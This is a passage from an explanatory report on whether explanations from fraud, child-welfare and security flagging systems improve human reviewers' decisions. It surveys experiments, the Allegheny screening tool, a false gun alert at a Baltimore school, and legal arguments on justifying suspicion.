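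Analysts took between 6 and 16 seconds longer with real explanations than with the score alone, and the increase was significant for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The explanations also made them more confident. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, which also had the largest loss.

The placebo explanations did not make the analysts more confident than the score alone did, and the analysts rated the information in the placebo arms as much poorer. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but their results hardly changed.

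### How far the two experiments conflict

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the accuracy gain in the earlier experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The two experiments' results are therefore more similar than that description suggests. They differ mainly in accuracy in the score-only arm, which was 51% when half the orders were fraudulent and 82% at the real fraud rate. At 51%, people were doing no better than guessing, so an explanation had much more room to improve their accuracy.

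The later experiment has serious weaknesses too. Its three analysts were the entire team available for this work, but three people may have habits that others don't share. They also went through the arms in sequence, starting with the data alone. TreeSHAP was the first explanation they saw, and the placebos came last. By then they may have learned to skip the explanations, which would make the placebos look faster than they were.

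Practice could also account for some of the rise in confidence, but probably not all of it, because confidence fell again in the placebo arms at the end.

The small number of frauds is a bigger problem. At a fraud rate of 15%, each arm contained only about 75. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and about 39% with real explanations. With so few frauds, a drop of that size could easily be chance, but it could also mean that explanations made analysts miss one more fraud in every ten.

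The study also tested only feature attributions, and only on orders with uncertain model scores. Attributions may be more useful when a high score has a strong basis. The analysts had little time with each display and did not get the feedback on their decisions that they would get at work, so they had no chance to learn when an explanation deserved attention.

### What the analysts wanted instead

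In interviews afterwards, one analyst said the explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. Another ignored them when they didn't make sense, which made the work faster. A third read each explanation and checked it against the order, which may account for some of the extra time.

They asked for reasons they could easily verify in the data and compare with their team's usual practice. They also wanted to know how accurate explanations had been for earlier transactions. The insurance analysts and mule analysts described earlier never asked for this kind of track record. These three may have thought of it because they had just spent days or weeks with explanations of unknown quality.

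One analyst wanted all the important facts in one window, to avoid scrolling. That would be easy to build and has nothing to do with how the model works.

### Larger groups, similar results

An earlier experiment with far more people, though less expert ones, found little benefit. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 undergraduates to check a model's predictions that certain people earned over $50,000 a year. The students saw ten predictions, each with the model's score and five facts about the person, then saw each one again with a SHAP chart.

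They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. The researchers treated any difference under five percentage points as too small to matter, and a statistical test confirmed that the true difference lay within that limit. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is small.

In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, checked predictions about pupils' maths results, some with a SHAP chart and some without. The charts again made no significant difference, but this time the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

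The charts did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who had a chart mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Directing attention this way can be unhelpful when a flag is a false alarm, because an accurate chart then highlights the facts that led the model to flag the case wrongly.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they simulate an input being unknown. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews across five data sets, including real card payments. For comparison, they reviewed some cases with the score but no explanation.

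None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The explanations that did best on technical tests, including faithfulness tests, were no clearer to the reviewers and did not make them more confident.

The best version multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 1.19, with a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. Someone who is right 75% of the time without an explanation would, across that range, be right between 71% and 84% of the time with one. The experiment makes a dramatic improvement unlikely, but it can't rule out a gain of five percentage points, which would be useful to a bank.

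Whether the model was right mattered much more than the explanation. Reviewers' accuracy fell steeply as the model's score got further from the truth. Some of those cases were probably hard for anyone, but the pattern is also consistent with reviewers mostly following the score. The study had no placebo arm, so the extra confidence could have come from the content of the charts or just from their presence.

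### Experiments in which explanations helped

In *Towards Meaningful Anomaly Detection*, Schemmer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) report the clearest case of explanations improving decisions. They trained an anomaly detector on New York taxi records and showed people eight unusual periods, four caused by extreme weather and four by holidays or other events. Participants had to say which type of cause explained each period. One group saw the data for each period and the three weeks before it. The other group also saw a counterfactual, a line showing the values the detector would have accepted as normal.

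People given counterfactual explanations were right 70% of the time, compared with 55% for people without them. They were not significantly faster.

The researchers recruited 66 people online but analysed only 43, mostly because the others had answered questions about the task wrongly or rushed through it. They also removed two statistical outliers, both from the group with explanations. In groups of just over 20, such exclusions can noticeably change an average.

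Still, this explanation might work when others don't, because the line shows what would have been normal at that hour, which people would otherwise have to estimate from three weeks of curves. Investigators can use that comparison without thinking about how the detector works. A placebo arm with a plausible but wrong line would have tested this directly.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) describes an experiment in which security analysts did better with fuller explanations. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each alert came with an AI recommendation, and each participant saw four alerts with each type of explanation.

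| Explanation beside the recommendation | Correct | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual, with sliders to try other values | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

A rise in accuracy from 65% to 82% would be impressive in a real security team, but Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, any display that persuaded people to follow them would raise accuracy, and the same display would lead them into mistakes when the AI was wrong. The results show signs of this problem, since less experienced participants sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically.

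Rajhans also counts changes of mind and calls those in the best arm "justified", but the measure includes any change, right or wrong. The study had no placebo arm, and its author works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Rajhans cautions that the sample was small and calls the design advice preliminary.

Another approach is to help analysts choose what to read instead of explaining the score. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a system that learns from earlier investigations which information to look at for a given network alert. The researchers tested it with simulated analysts, software agents trained to request information and classify alerts. On one of two data sets, the system's suggestions cut the agents' false positives by 35 to 80%. But in about 15 cases across both data sets, an agent switched from a right answer to a wrong one after taking a suggestion.

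The idea fits the fraud analyst's wish for one window with the important facts, but results from simulated analysts are weak evidence about people. A display that showed only the suggested information could also hide a fact that would clear someone, and an overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this.

Explanations have also helped people judge whether texts are deceptive. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people did this with an AI's help, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper also proposes estimating, before a trial, how much better people could do if they made full use of the information they had. The potential gain over the AI's prediction alone was roughly 10% for judging deception and 15% for judging whether a text was positive or negative.

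Such an estimate would be useful to a bank, because some explanations add almost nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their fraud model picked up the same signals as the analysts. If so, the analysts already knew about the signals listed in the explanations.

### Opinions are a poor substitute

Many studies ask analysts whether an explanation helps but don't measure its effect on their decisions, which takes much more work. The favourable reports from OCBC's analysts about written explanations are opinions, as are the Rabobank analysts' ratings of the display of similar past cases. Weerts and colleagues tested that display for accuracy only with simulated users.

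A related shortcut is to compare the explanation with what experts expect. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025) reports strong agreement between the features that explanation methods picked out and those security analysts had named as important. This agreement makes the explanations plausible to analysts, but it doesn't show that reading them helps anyone sort alerts better. Analysts may also learn little from explanations that always match their expectations.

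Investigators' opinions of explanations can be unreliable, and those of the three fraud analysts would not have helped the retailer choose a display. In the 2021 experiment, LIME was their least favourite method, perhaps because one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. In the 2022 experiment, the same three analysts were most confident with LIME and most often rated its information as high quality.

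*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examined explanations that a language model had written from SHAP values. Earlier tests had rated such explanations highly for plausibility and coherence. The study used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as stand-ins for human readers and gave them five kinds of task about forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one, they had to estimate the size of the forecast's error. They got 41.7% right with the SHAP values and the forecaster's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanation.

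The texts did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. They raised the models' stated confidence, and a placebo test showed that any text had this effect, regardless of its content. The texts also made the models worse at noticing when a forecast was based on abnormal data, for which the forecaster was unreliable.

This is weak evidence about human investigators because it comes from two models, both now old. The result is still worth testing in people, since a bank most needs its analysts to be doubtful when the detector is applied to a kind of customer that wasn't in its training data. Lukassen and colleagues also cite work by Shymanski and colleagues in which people found placebo explanations as satisfying as useful ones. The three fraud analysts didn't, perhaps because they knew the subject.

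### Noticing discrimination

None of these experiments tested whether explanations expose a detector that treats a group unfairly, as supporters of explanations often hope. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani which found that explanations can lead people to trust a biased model, so explanations could even make unfair treatment harder to notice.

In a trial, researchers could deliberately train one detector to rely on nationality and another not to, then mix their flags in one queue. The trial would test whether reviewers who see explanations clear more of the people the biased detector wrongly flagged than reviewers who don't, without also clearing more of the guilty. A harder version would have the biased detector use a stand-in for nationality, such as postcode, because reviewers may see nothing wrong with a postcode in a list of reasons.

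### What a sound trial needs

According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few experiments have examined how such displays affect security analysts' escalation decisions, particularly where one type of error is more serious than the other. The experiments with human reviewers vary a lot in how closely they resemble real work.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Cases | Arm without an explanation | Placebo arm |
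|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues | 159, mostly students | Incomes and maths results | Yes, with the score | No |
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Real orders, 50% fraud | Yes, with the score | No |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Real orders, 15% fraud | Yes, with the score | Yes |
| Schemmer and colleagues | 43 online workers | Taxi data, 50% relevant | Yes, flag and data only | No |
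| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Simulated alerts | Confidence bar only | No |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37, of whom 5 fraud analysts | Five data sets, one of real payments | Yes, with the score | No |

Only Amarasinghe and colleagues combined professional reviewers, a real base rate, a score-only arm and a placebo. Their study is the best single piece of evidence on whether attribution charts help fraud analysts, but it had only three participants and is weak evidence about welfare investigators or the police.

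A study that doesn't test the model's score without explanations may be unable to show whether the explanations help. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of five anaesthetists who predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge. The study didn't test the score alone, which might have helped them just as much.

A trial should also report its results separately for true cases and innocent ones. An explanation that merely makes people more lenient or more suspicious can look like an improvement if the sample contains more of the cases that this shift helps them judge correctly. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,277 people judged whether texts were written by AI or by a person, in seven arms, one of which had no explanation. A pilot had suggested that some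 explanations pushed readers towards answering "human", so the researchers let the effect of each type of explanation differ between AI-written and human-written texts.

The fraud experiment shows why that choice matters. At the error rates it found, using the score alone on 1,000 orders, 150 of them fraudulent, would mean about 76 missed frauds and 102 honest customers turned away. Adding LIME would change those figures to about 92 and 68. The differences may be due to chance, but if they are real, LIME would spare 34 honest customers and miss 16 more frauds. That would be worthwhile if a missed fraud were at most about twice as bad as a wrongful refusal. The retailer's weights make it nearly four times as bad for orders of equal value, so by those weights LIME would make the results worse.

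Those weights count only the retailer's money. A customer whose order the retailer declines can usually pay with another card, but a family whose benefits stop may be unable to pay the rent. A welfare agency that used the same formula would record almost none of that harm. The results should report wrongful suspicion separately, including the innocent people whom reviewers escalate, because an escalation can mean a phone call, a delay or a deeper search.

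Trials at real base rates require many reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of true cases caught, at the usual significance level, each arm needs about 385 true cases. At a base rate of 15%, that is nearly 2,600 flags per arm, five times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues used. Four arms would need over 10,000 reviews, which would take investigators about 3,400 hours at 20 minutes each, the rough figure for American banks. Adding extra true cases to the sample would reduce the number of reviews, but it would repeat the problem in the 2021 experiment, where the analysts' expectations no longer matched the queue.

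A bank could avoid most of that cost by running the trial on flags its investigators already have to review. The software would randomly show or hide the explanation for each new flag. To score the decisions, the bank would need an answer from a source other than the same investigator, such as a customer's later complaint about a fraudulent charge or a second team's review of a random sample. The placebo arm, which shows made-up reasons, should use only closed cases so that those reasons can't affect whether a real customer is reported to the authorities.

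## Designs that leave the judgement with the investigator

Even when a trial shows that a certain display improves decisions, the investigators may not be deciding anything themselves. If a detector is right about nearly every flag, someone who approves them all without reading them will do almost as well as an expert.

A flagging system supports an investigator's judgement rather than replacing it if the investigator can reach a conclusion that differs from the flag, record it and act on it. The investigator also has to disagree mainly with flags that are wrong, and an override rate doesn't measure that. Of the 2,780 flags in the first section's example, 800 were true and 1,980 were false. If two investigators each worked through all of them and closed 1,500 (the figures are invented), they would have the same override rate, even if one closed only false flags and the other closed many true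 ones.

| Investigator | False flags closed | True flags closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes cases without looking at the evidence | 1,068 (54%) | 432 (54%) | 0 points |
| Judges each case | 1,400 (71%) | 100 (13%) | 58 points |

Both overrode the system 54% of the time, and only the last column shows the difference between them. A signature on the file is even weaker evidence, because both would have signed all 2,780 files.

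### Relying on the system too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong flag despite information against it, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Research cited in the paper found that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and that having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

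The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when it is more accurate than they are. Flagging systems are likely to cause this because most of their flags are usually false. An investigator who has closed forty false alarms from one rule may close the next one without reviewing it.

The same person can make both errors, dismissing everything from a noisy rule and approving everything from a model with a good reputation. A general warning not to trust the system would probably reduce the second error and increase the first. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that US agencies using AI against fraud should treat such habits as a design problem and audit how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate its model is.

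### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score since August 2016. When somebody reports possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool rates the report from 1 to 20, using county records on the people involved. The tool's first version also labelled a report "mandatory screen-in" if it had a high score for the risk that a child would have to leave home. A screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

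During the first year, a fault made some scores wrong. Live database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the county's records, so a family with a long history could get a low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners saw with recalculated scores for 11,802 reports.

Screeners overrode 34% of all mandatory labels by not sending the report for investigation. They overrode mistaken labels more often, as they should, but 57% of those still led to an investigation, compared with the 43% they overrode. Some of the investigated families may have needed it anyway, since a lower score doesn't prove that a child is safe.

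The screeners coped better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated reports they sent on led the county to open a case, compared with 15% of the others. This is probably the study's best evidence that the screeners' judgement was sound, because it rests on what the county decided after a visit and not only on a corrected score from the same model.

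This doesn't show that anyone noticed the fault. Screeners could hear the allegation and open the records themselves, so they could reach a sensible decision without suspecting the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access mattered, along with the screeners' experience of working without a score, and they wonder whether newer staff would do as well. Ten years after the launch, the county probably has many screeners who have never worked without one.

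The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that, with a list of the inputs, screeners might have noticed the false zeros, or might have decided that they didn't need to open the records.

### What the screeners knew, and what disagreeing cost them

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues later observed and interviewed the county's screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the tool, the screeners didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to see how the score changed, in effect building their own counterfactual explanations.

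Some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. Screeners were free to disagree, but only those who disagreed with a mandatory label had to go to a supervisor. Asking for a short written reason whichever way a screener decides would remove much of that imbalance, but add a little work to every case.

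Even so, the screeners' decisions differed a lot from the tool's. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
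|---|---|---|---|
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Following the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more children in both groups, which accounts for part of the larger gap. The screeners' gap may be smaller partly because they gave less weight to old records. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, quotes a worker saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

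The county's summary cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the tool cut the racial gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 points. This doesn't contradict Stapleton and colleagues' result, because Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners with and without the tool, while Stapleton and colleagues mainly compared screeners using the tool with the tool alone.

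It is much less clear whether the tool or the screeners were more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time and the screeners 46.5%. After the county sent corrected data, the figures became 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion. The measure also favours the tool, because it counts a decision as right if the decision fits the outcome that the tool was built to predict. Screeners also considered what the caller had just told them.

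### The tool today

Allegheny County still uses the tool. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an undated web page from the county's Department of Human Services, online in October 2026, describes the tool as support for professional judgement.

But the rules for using it have changed since the fault. According to the 2024 summary, a report with a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 in the household now gets a high-risk label, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the report gets a low-risk label and the software preselects closing it. The screener sees the label in place of the number. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county reports that they regularly do.

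The low-risk default needs closer watching because nobody visits the home when the county closes a report, so a wrong closure may stay hidden until another call comes in. When the county investigates a family wrongly, the person who visits can correct the mistake. In the first version of the tool, screeners still investigated about 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores. That result doesn't show how often they would do so now that "close" is already selected.

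Once the county decides to investigate, neither the investigator nor any caseworker sees the score. This part of the design protects their independent judgement well, so their findings can serve as a better check on the tool than if the investigators had started from its score.

### A trial that counted injuries

Agreement with a score, or with a corrected score, is a poor measure of a good decision. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records instead. They ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, covering 4,681 reports or families. (The paper gives the number without naming the unit in its summary.)

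Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20, which they did in at least 73% of decisions. The score did not set a default decision, and the teams did not need anyone's permission to disagree with it.

Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. A manager who measured success by agreement with the score might have concluded that the tool had failed.

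Grimon and Mills think the tool helped by saving the teams from searching through a family's history. Notes from the meetings suggest that the teams then paid more attention to facts outside the score, such as a recent change in the household. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. The trial did not test this directly, because letting the tool decide was legally and practically impossible.

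The trial took place in one county. It tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show whether the voluntary score, the group discussion or the freedom to disagree mattered most.

### Five designs and their costs

A system can hide its score until the investigator has written down a first opinion, which applies the idea behind sequential unmasking to a queue. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 people made choices about food with a simulated AI's help. Some answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than ordinary displays with explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs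 that worked best, and professional investigators with a backlog might like them even less.

Investigators who can't see a case's score still know that a detector picked it. A bank could mix in some unflagged cases so that investigators can't assume every case in the queue was flagged. In the worked example, making these cases 5% of the queue would add 139 cases and about 46 hours of work. The bank would also learn something about the cases its detector misses.

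Miller (2023) goes further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and proposes "evaluative AI", which makes no recommendation. The investigator names possible explanations, and the software lists the evidence for and against each. The student with eleven new payers, for example, might be a money mule, or she might be collecting money for a group. The money left quickly, which fits both explanations. The equal payments of $800 and the travel agency that received the money fit the second much better, but the chart of her score showed neither.

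Miller's paper proposes the idea but doesn't test it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Towards the New XAI* and found that people decided more accurately than when they were given recommendations, though they also rejected sound advice slightly more often. The design depends on somebody thinking of an innocent explanation, so the software should probably suggest a few from similar cases that investigators have cleared.

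The Allegheny study supports giving investigators direct links to the raw records, though the evidence is indirect. Screeners in the study could look past a faulty score, but they all had access to the records, so the researchers couldn't compare them with screeners who lacked it.

There is also only indirect support for giving investigators a short list of the information the detector lacks. Grimon and Mills note that the Colorado workers had a clear idea of what went into the score, and the workers used that knowledge to direct their attention elsewhere. The Allegheny screeners had no such list and resorted to experiments. When researchers later showed possible new designs to twelve of the county's screeners and supervisors, the participants strongly favoured those that offered more understanding, control and feedback.

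The table gives the estimated time each design would add to the 927 hours that the 2,780 flags already take at 20 minutes each. The minutes per flag are assumptions.

| Design | Extra time per flag | Extra hours | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion before the score | 1 minute | 46 | Low at first, since it feels like doing the work twice |
| Evidence for and against each hypothesis | 3 minutes | 139 | Unknown among investigators |
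| Forced pause | 30 seconds | 23 | Low, especially for obvious cases |
| Links to the exact records | 2 minutes | 93 | High, because investigators already read records |
| List of what the detector can't see | 5 seconds | 4 | Probably high, but people may stop reading it |

The links and the list seem worth having on every flag. A written first opinion is easier to justify where a mistake would mean somebody loses an income or a child. Weighing rival hypotheses suits the few cases that remain unclear after a first look. A forced pause is the least attractive design, because an investigator can wait it out without thinking about the case.

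### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The wrong action can follow even when an investigator reaches the right conclusion and records it. On 20 October 2025, at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, a system that searches camera images for guns flagged a student who was holding a bag of Doritos.

Eight days later, Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a joint statement with the county police, reprinted in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. According to the statement, trained safety staff decide whether to validate an alert and notify the police or to cancel it. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes".

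The system, made by Omnilert, sent its alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a safety coordinator from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. Police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

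Officers drew their guns on the student and found no weapon. ABC 17 News reported that he told a television station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

Maryland's inspector general for education then investigated. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened a link in the alert's text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text message with the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

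The reviewers rejected the alert within two minutes, but they sent their correction as a separate message, and the original alert looked the same as before. The description also changed as people passed it on. Eleven minutes after the rejection, a possible gun in a camera image had become a person with a weapon in the report that reached the officers, which sounded like a finding rather than a flag. A coordinator from the officers' own department had helped to cancel the alert.

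Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them from the police. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and training staff twice a year. Training helps, but an alert that changes when somebody cancels it would be a better safeguard. Anyone who opened the link after 7:06 would then see "Cancelled: no weapon" across the image, however far they zoomed in.

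Sending fewer alerts would also help. Staff had received thousands since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Each alert sent to someone without the authority to cancel it is another chance for the same mistake.

Explanations of the flag still differ. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered it. The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race. That doesn't rule out bias, because a detector can make more mistakes about one group without having race as an input. The student's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

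### Feeding dispositions back into the detector

Dispositions should also go to the people who maintain the detector, who can use them to improve later flags. For example, the fraud tool that Ding and colleagues built proposes rules that cover most of the cases an analyst has confirmed and few others. The analyst can edit the rules before they go into use.

Review also improved a detector in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026), a study of AI agents solving arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers. The detector was supposed to label whether a wrong value had affected the agent's later work, but a reviewer found that it missed corrections that agents had made in their text or inside longer calculations. After the researchers fixed this, the number of faults that the detector couldn't decide fell from 56 to 6 out of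 155 for one model.

This kind of repair requires investigators to record a reason with each disposition. An investigator might close a case because the detector misread a record, because the customer had sold a house, or because there was no time to finish. A case closed for lack of time provides no evidence about the customer, so labelling it innocent would train the detector on an effect of the backlog.

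### When reviewers see the answer first

A reviewer's decisions are a poor test of a detector if the reviewer starts from the detector's answer. In the audit by Adeniji and colleagues, one of the researchers reviewed 90 records of agents' work with the automatic labels visible. For 67 of them, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. The labels from the detector for correct final answers matched the reviewer's in 67 out of 67 cases, all of them one-step confirmations.

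Suppose a detector is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer confirms 74% of them without checking. If the reviewer finds every error in the rest, the detector will appear to be wrong in only 2.6% of cases.

Adeniji and colleagues accept that their procedure favours agreement, but they didn't measure by how much. For correct answers, it may have made no difference. Two other people who couldn't see the labels reviewed 40 randomly chosen records and also agreed with that detector every time. That is unsurprising for arithmetic, but whether a bank customer was laundering money is much harder to settle.

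A high agreement rate can mislead even when the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the detector. Another detector labelled whether an agent had checked the calculator's work, and it matched the reviewer in 67 of 81 cases (83%). But the reviewer had found no checking in 75 of the 81, so a detector that always answered "no" would have matched 93% of the time. The main cause of the disagreements is more useful to a developer than the agreement rate. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had counted a repeated calculation as a check.

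A bank would get better evidence from blind review of a small random sample. It should also keep the detector's original output next to the investigator's correction, as Adeniji and colleagues do, because overwriting the output would erase the evidence of the mistake.

### Exclusions that nobody revisits

Feedback from false alarms is often recorded as an exclusion, and exclusions pile up in a public collection of security rules, as the first section described. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U also found that this happened across many rules, not just a few noisy ones. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with, and 37 ended with fewer.

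A one-line change can alter which cases a rule flags. One rule raises an alert when a program reads the part of a Windows computer's memory that holds passwords. To stop false alarms, a maintainer added an ordinary Windows program to the rule's list of exceptions. The rule kept its name, structure and even its modification date, but it no longer raised an alert when that program read the memory.

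Of the exclusions that maintainers removed, they removed 76% in the first year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest this is because a rule's firing is usually what prompts people to review it, and an exclusion stops the rule from firing in exactly the cases that would show the exclusion to be a mistake. Maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions when a rule was the only one covering a particular method of attack.

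Some exclusions are also easy to abuse. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of those based on a file's name or location just by choosing the right filename. A bank would have the same weakness if it ignored large credits with "house sale" in the payment reference, since anyone can type those words. Ignoring credits from a solicitor's account that the bank has verified would be much safer.

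The researchers recommend starting a review with exclusions that are both broad and easy to satisfy, which make up about 12% of file-based exclusions. The collection is public and serves many organisations, so the proportions may differ within a single bank or security team.

An expiry date would make somebody review each exclusion. Before renewing an exclusion, the detector's owner could run the rule without it for a week, keep the extra flags out of the main queue, and have an investigator check a sample of them. If every flag in the sample has the innocent explanation that the exclusion assumes, the owner can renew the exclusion with a new expiry date and a record of who checked.

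## Reasons owed to the person flagged and to the courts

The student's bank may have to tell her, or a judge, why it looked into her account. The chart of her score shows what raised it, such as eleven new payers and fast withdrawals. But even a perfect explanation of how the model produced the score can't establish whether those facts were a good reason to investigate her.

The cause of a flag may not justify it. If the classifier had raised her score because of her nationality, a faithful explanation would include this, and the bank would have to discard the flag. Facts that played no part in the flag can also justify further questions. If the investigator found that one of the eleven payers had reported his $800 as stolen, that would be a reason to ask more, even though the detector didn't have this information. According to *Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017), an official can't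 justify a search by saying that he badly wanted to make it, or that there is a good reason he isn't allowed to reveal, even if both are true.

### Whether accuracy alone can justify suspicion

Brennan-Marquez, a legal scholar, imagines a "Contraband Detector" that uses more than 100 variables to find homes with illegal weapons. It outputs an address without reasons and is right 80% of the time. The police ask a judge for a warrant to search one flat in New York and offer only that success rate. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "probable cause" for a warrant, and 80% sounds probable enough. The argument for refusing runs roughly like this:

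1. Before the state intrudes on someone, it must account for its decision to a judge who can say no.
2. The judge has to ask whether wrongdoing explains the known facts better than the best innocent account does.
3. That comparison is possible only if the judge knows the facts, can trace how they led to the suspicion, and has enough of them to suggest more than one explanation.
4. The judge also has to protect values other than accuracy, such as equal treatment, freedom of association and limits on police discretion.
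5. A success rate across all cases supplies none of this for the case at hand.
6. A success rate alone, however high, therefore can't justify the search.

The conclusion leaves room for detectors. Police could still cite a tool's output among their other facts, as long as people can understand it.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise, as an example about electricity shows. Suppose that 80% of homes using ten times the average amount have turned out to contain drug factories. The theory that another such home contains one is easy to follow, but the occupant might be running a computer server, and a judge can't tell which from the meter reading.

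For the fourth premise, suppose the detector lists 1,000 flats, 800 of which contain weapons. If police were sure of getting a warrant for every address, they would probably choose which ones to search as they liked. Also, no one could tell from the success rate whether the tool mostly finds weapons linked to street crime or weapons owned by members of a gun-rights group who object to registration on principle.

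Other legal scholars cited by Brennan-Marquez reply that all evidence is statistical. An officer who infers from a swerving car that its driver is drunk relies on how often swerving drivers are drunk. A story about the case only hides that rate, which can be very low. In a lawsuit over New York's stop-and-frisk programme, the court found that only 6% of stops led to an arrest, although officers routinely recorded reasons. A street stop is a smaller intrusion than a home search, so the 6% isn't strictly comparable with the imaginary 80%. Still, a well-measured error rate would protect innocent people better than stories that so rarely lead to an arrest.

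Selbst (2017) argues in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* that courts need explanations, but that each explanation has to answer a particular question. When the US Supreme Court has dealt with anonymous tips, it has been concerned with whether the tipster was reliable, and police could address that concern by checking some of the details. Testing a detector addresses the same concern about reliability. If the concern is discrimination, testers can vary a person's race, along with whatever tends to accompany it, and see how the output changes. Neither kind of test requires understanding the whole model.

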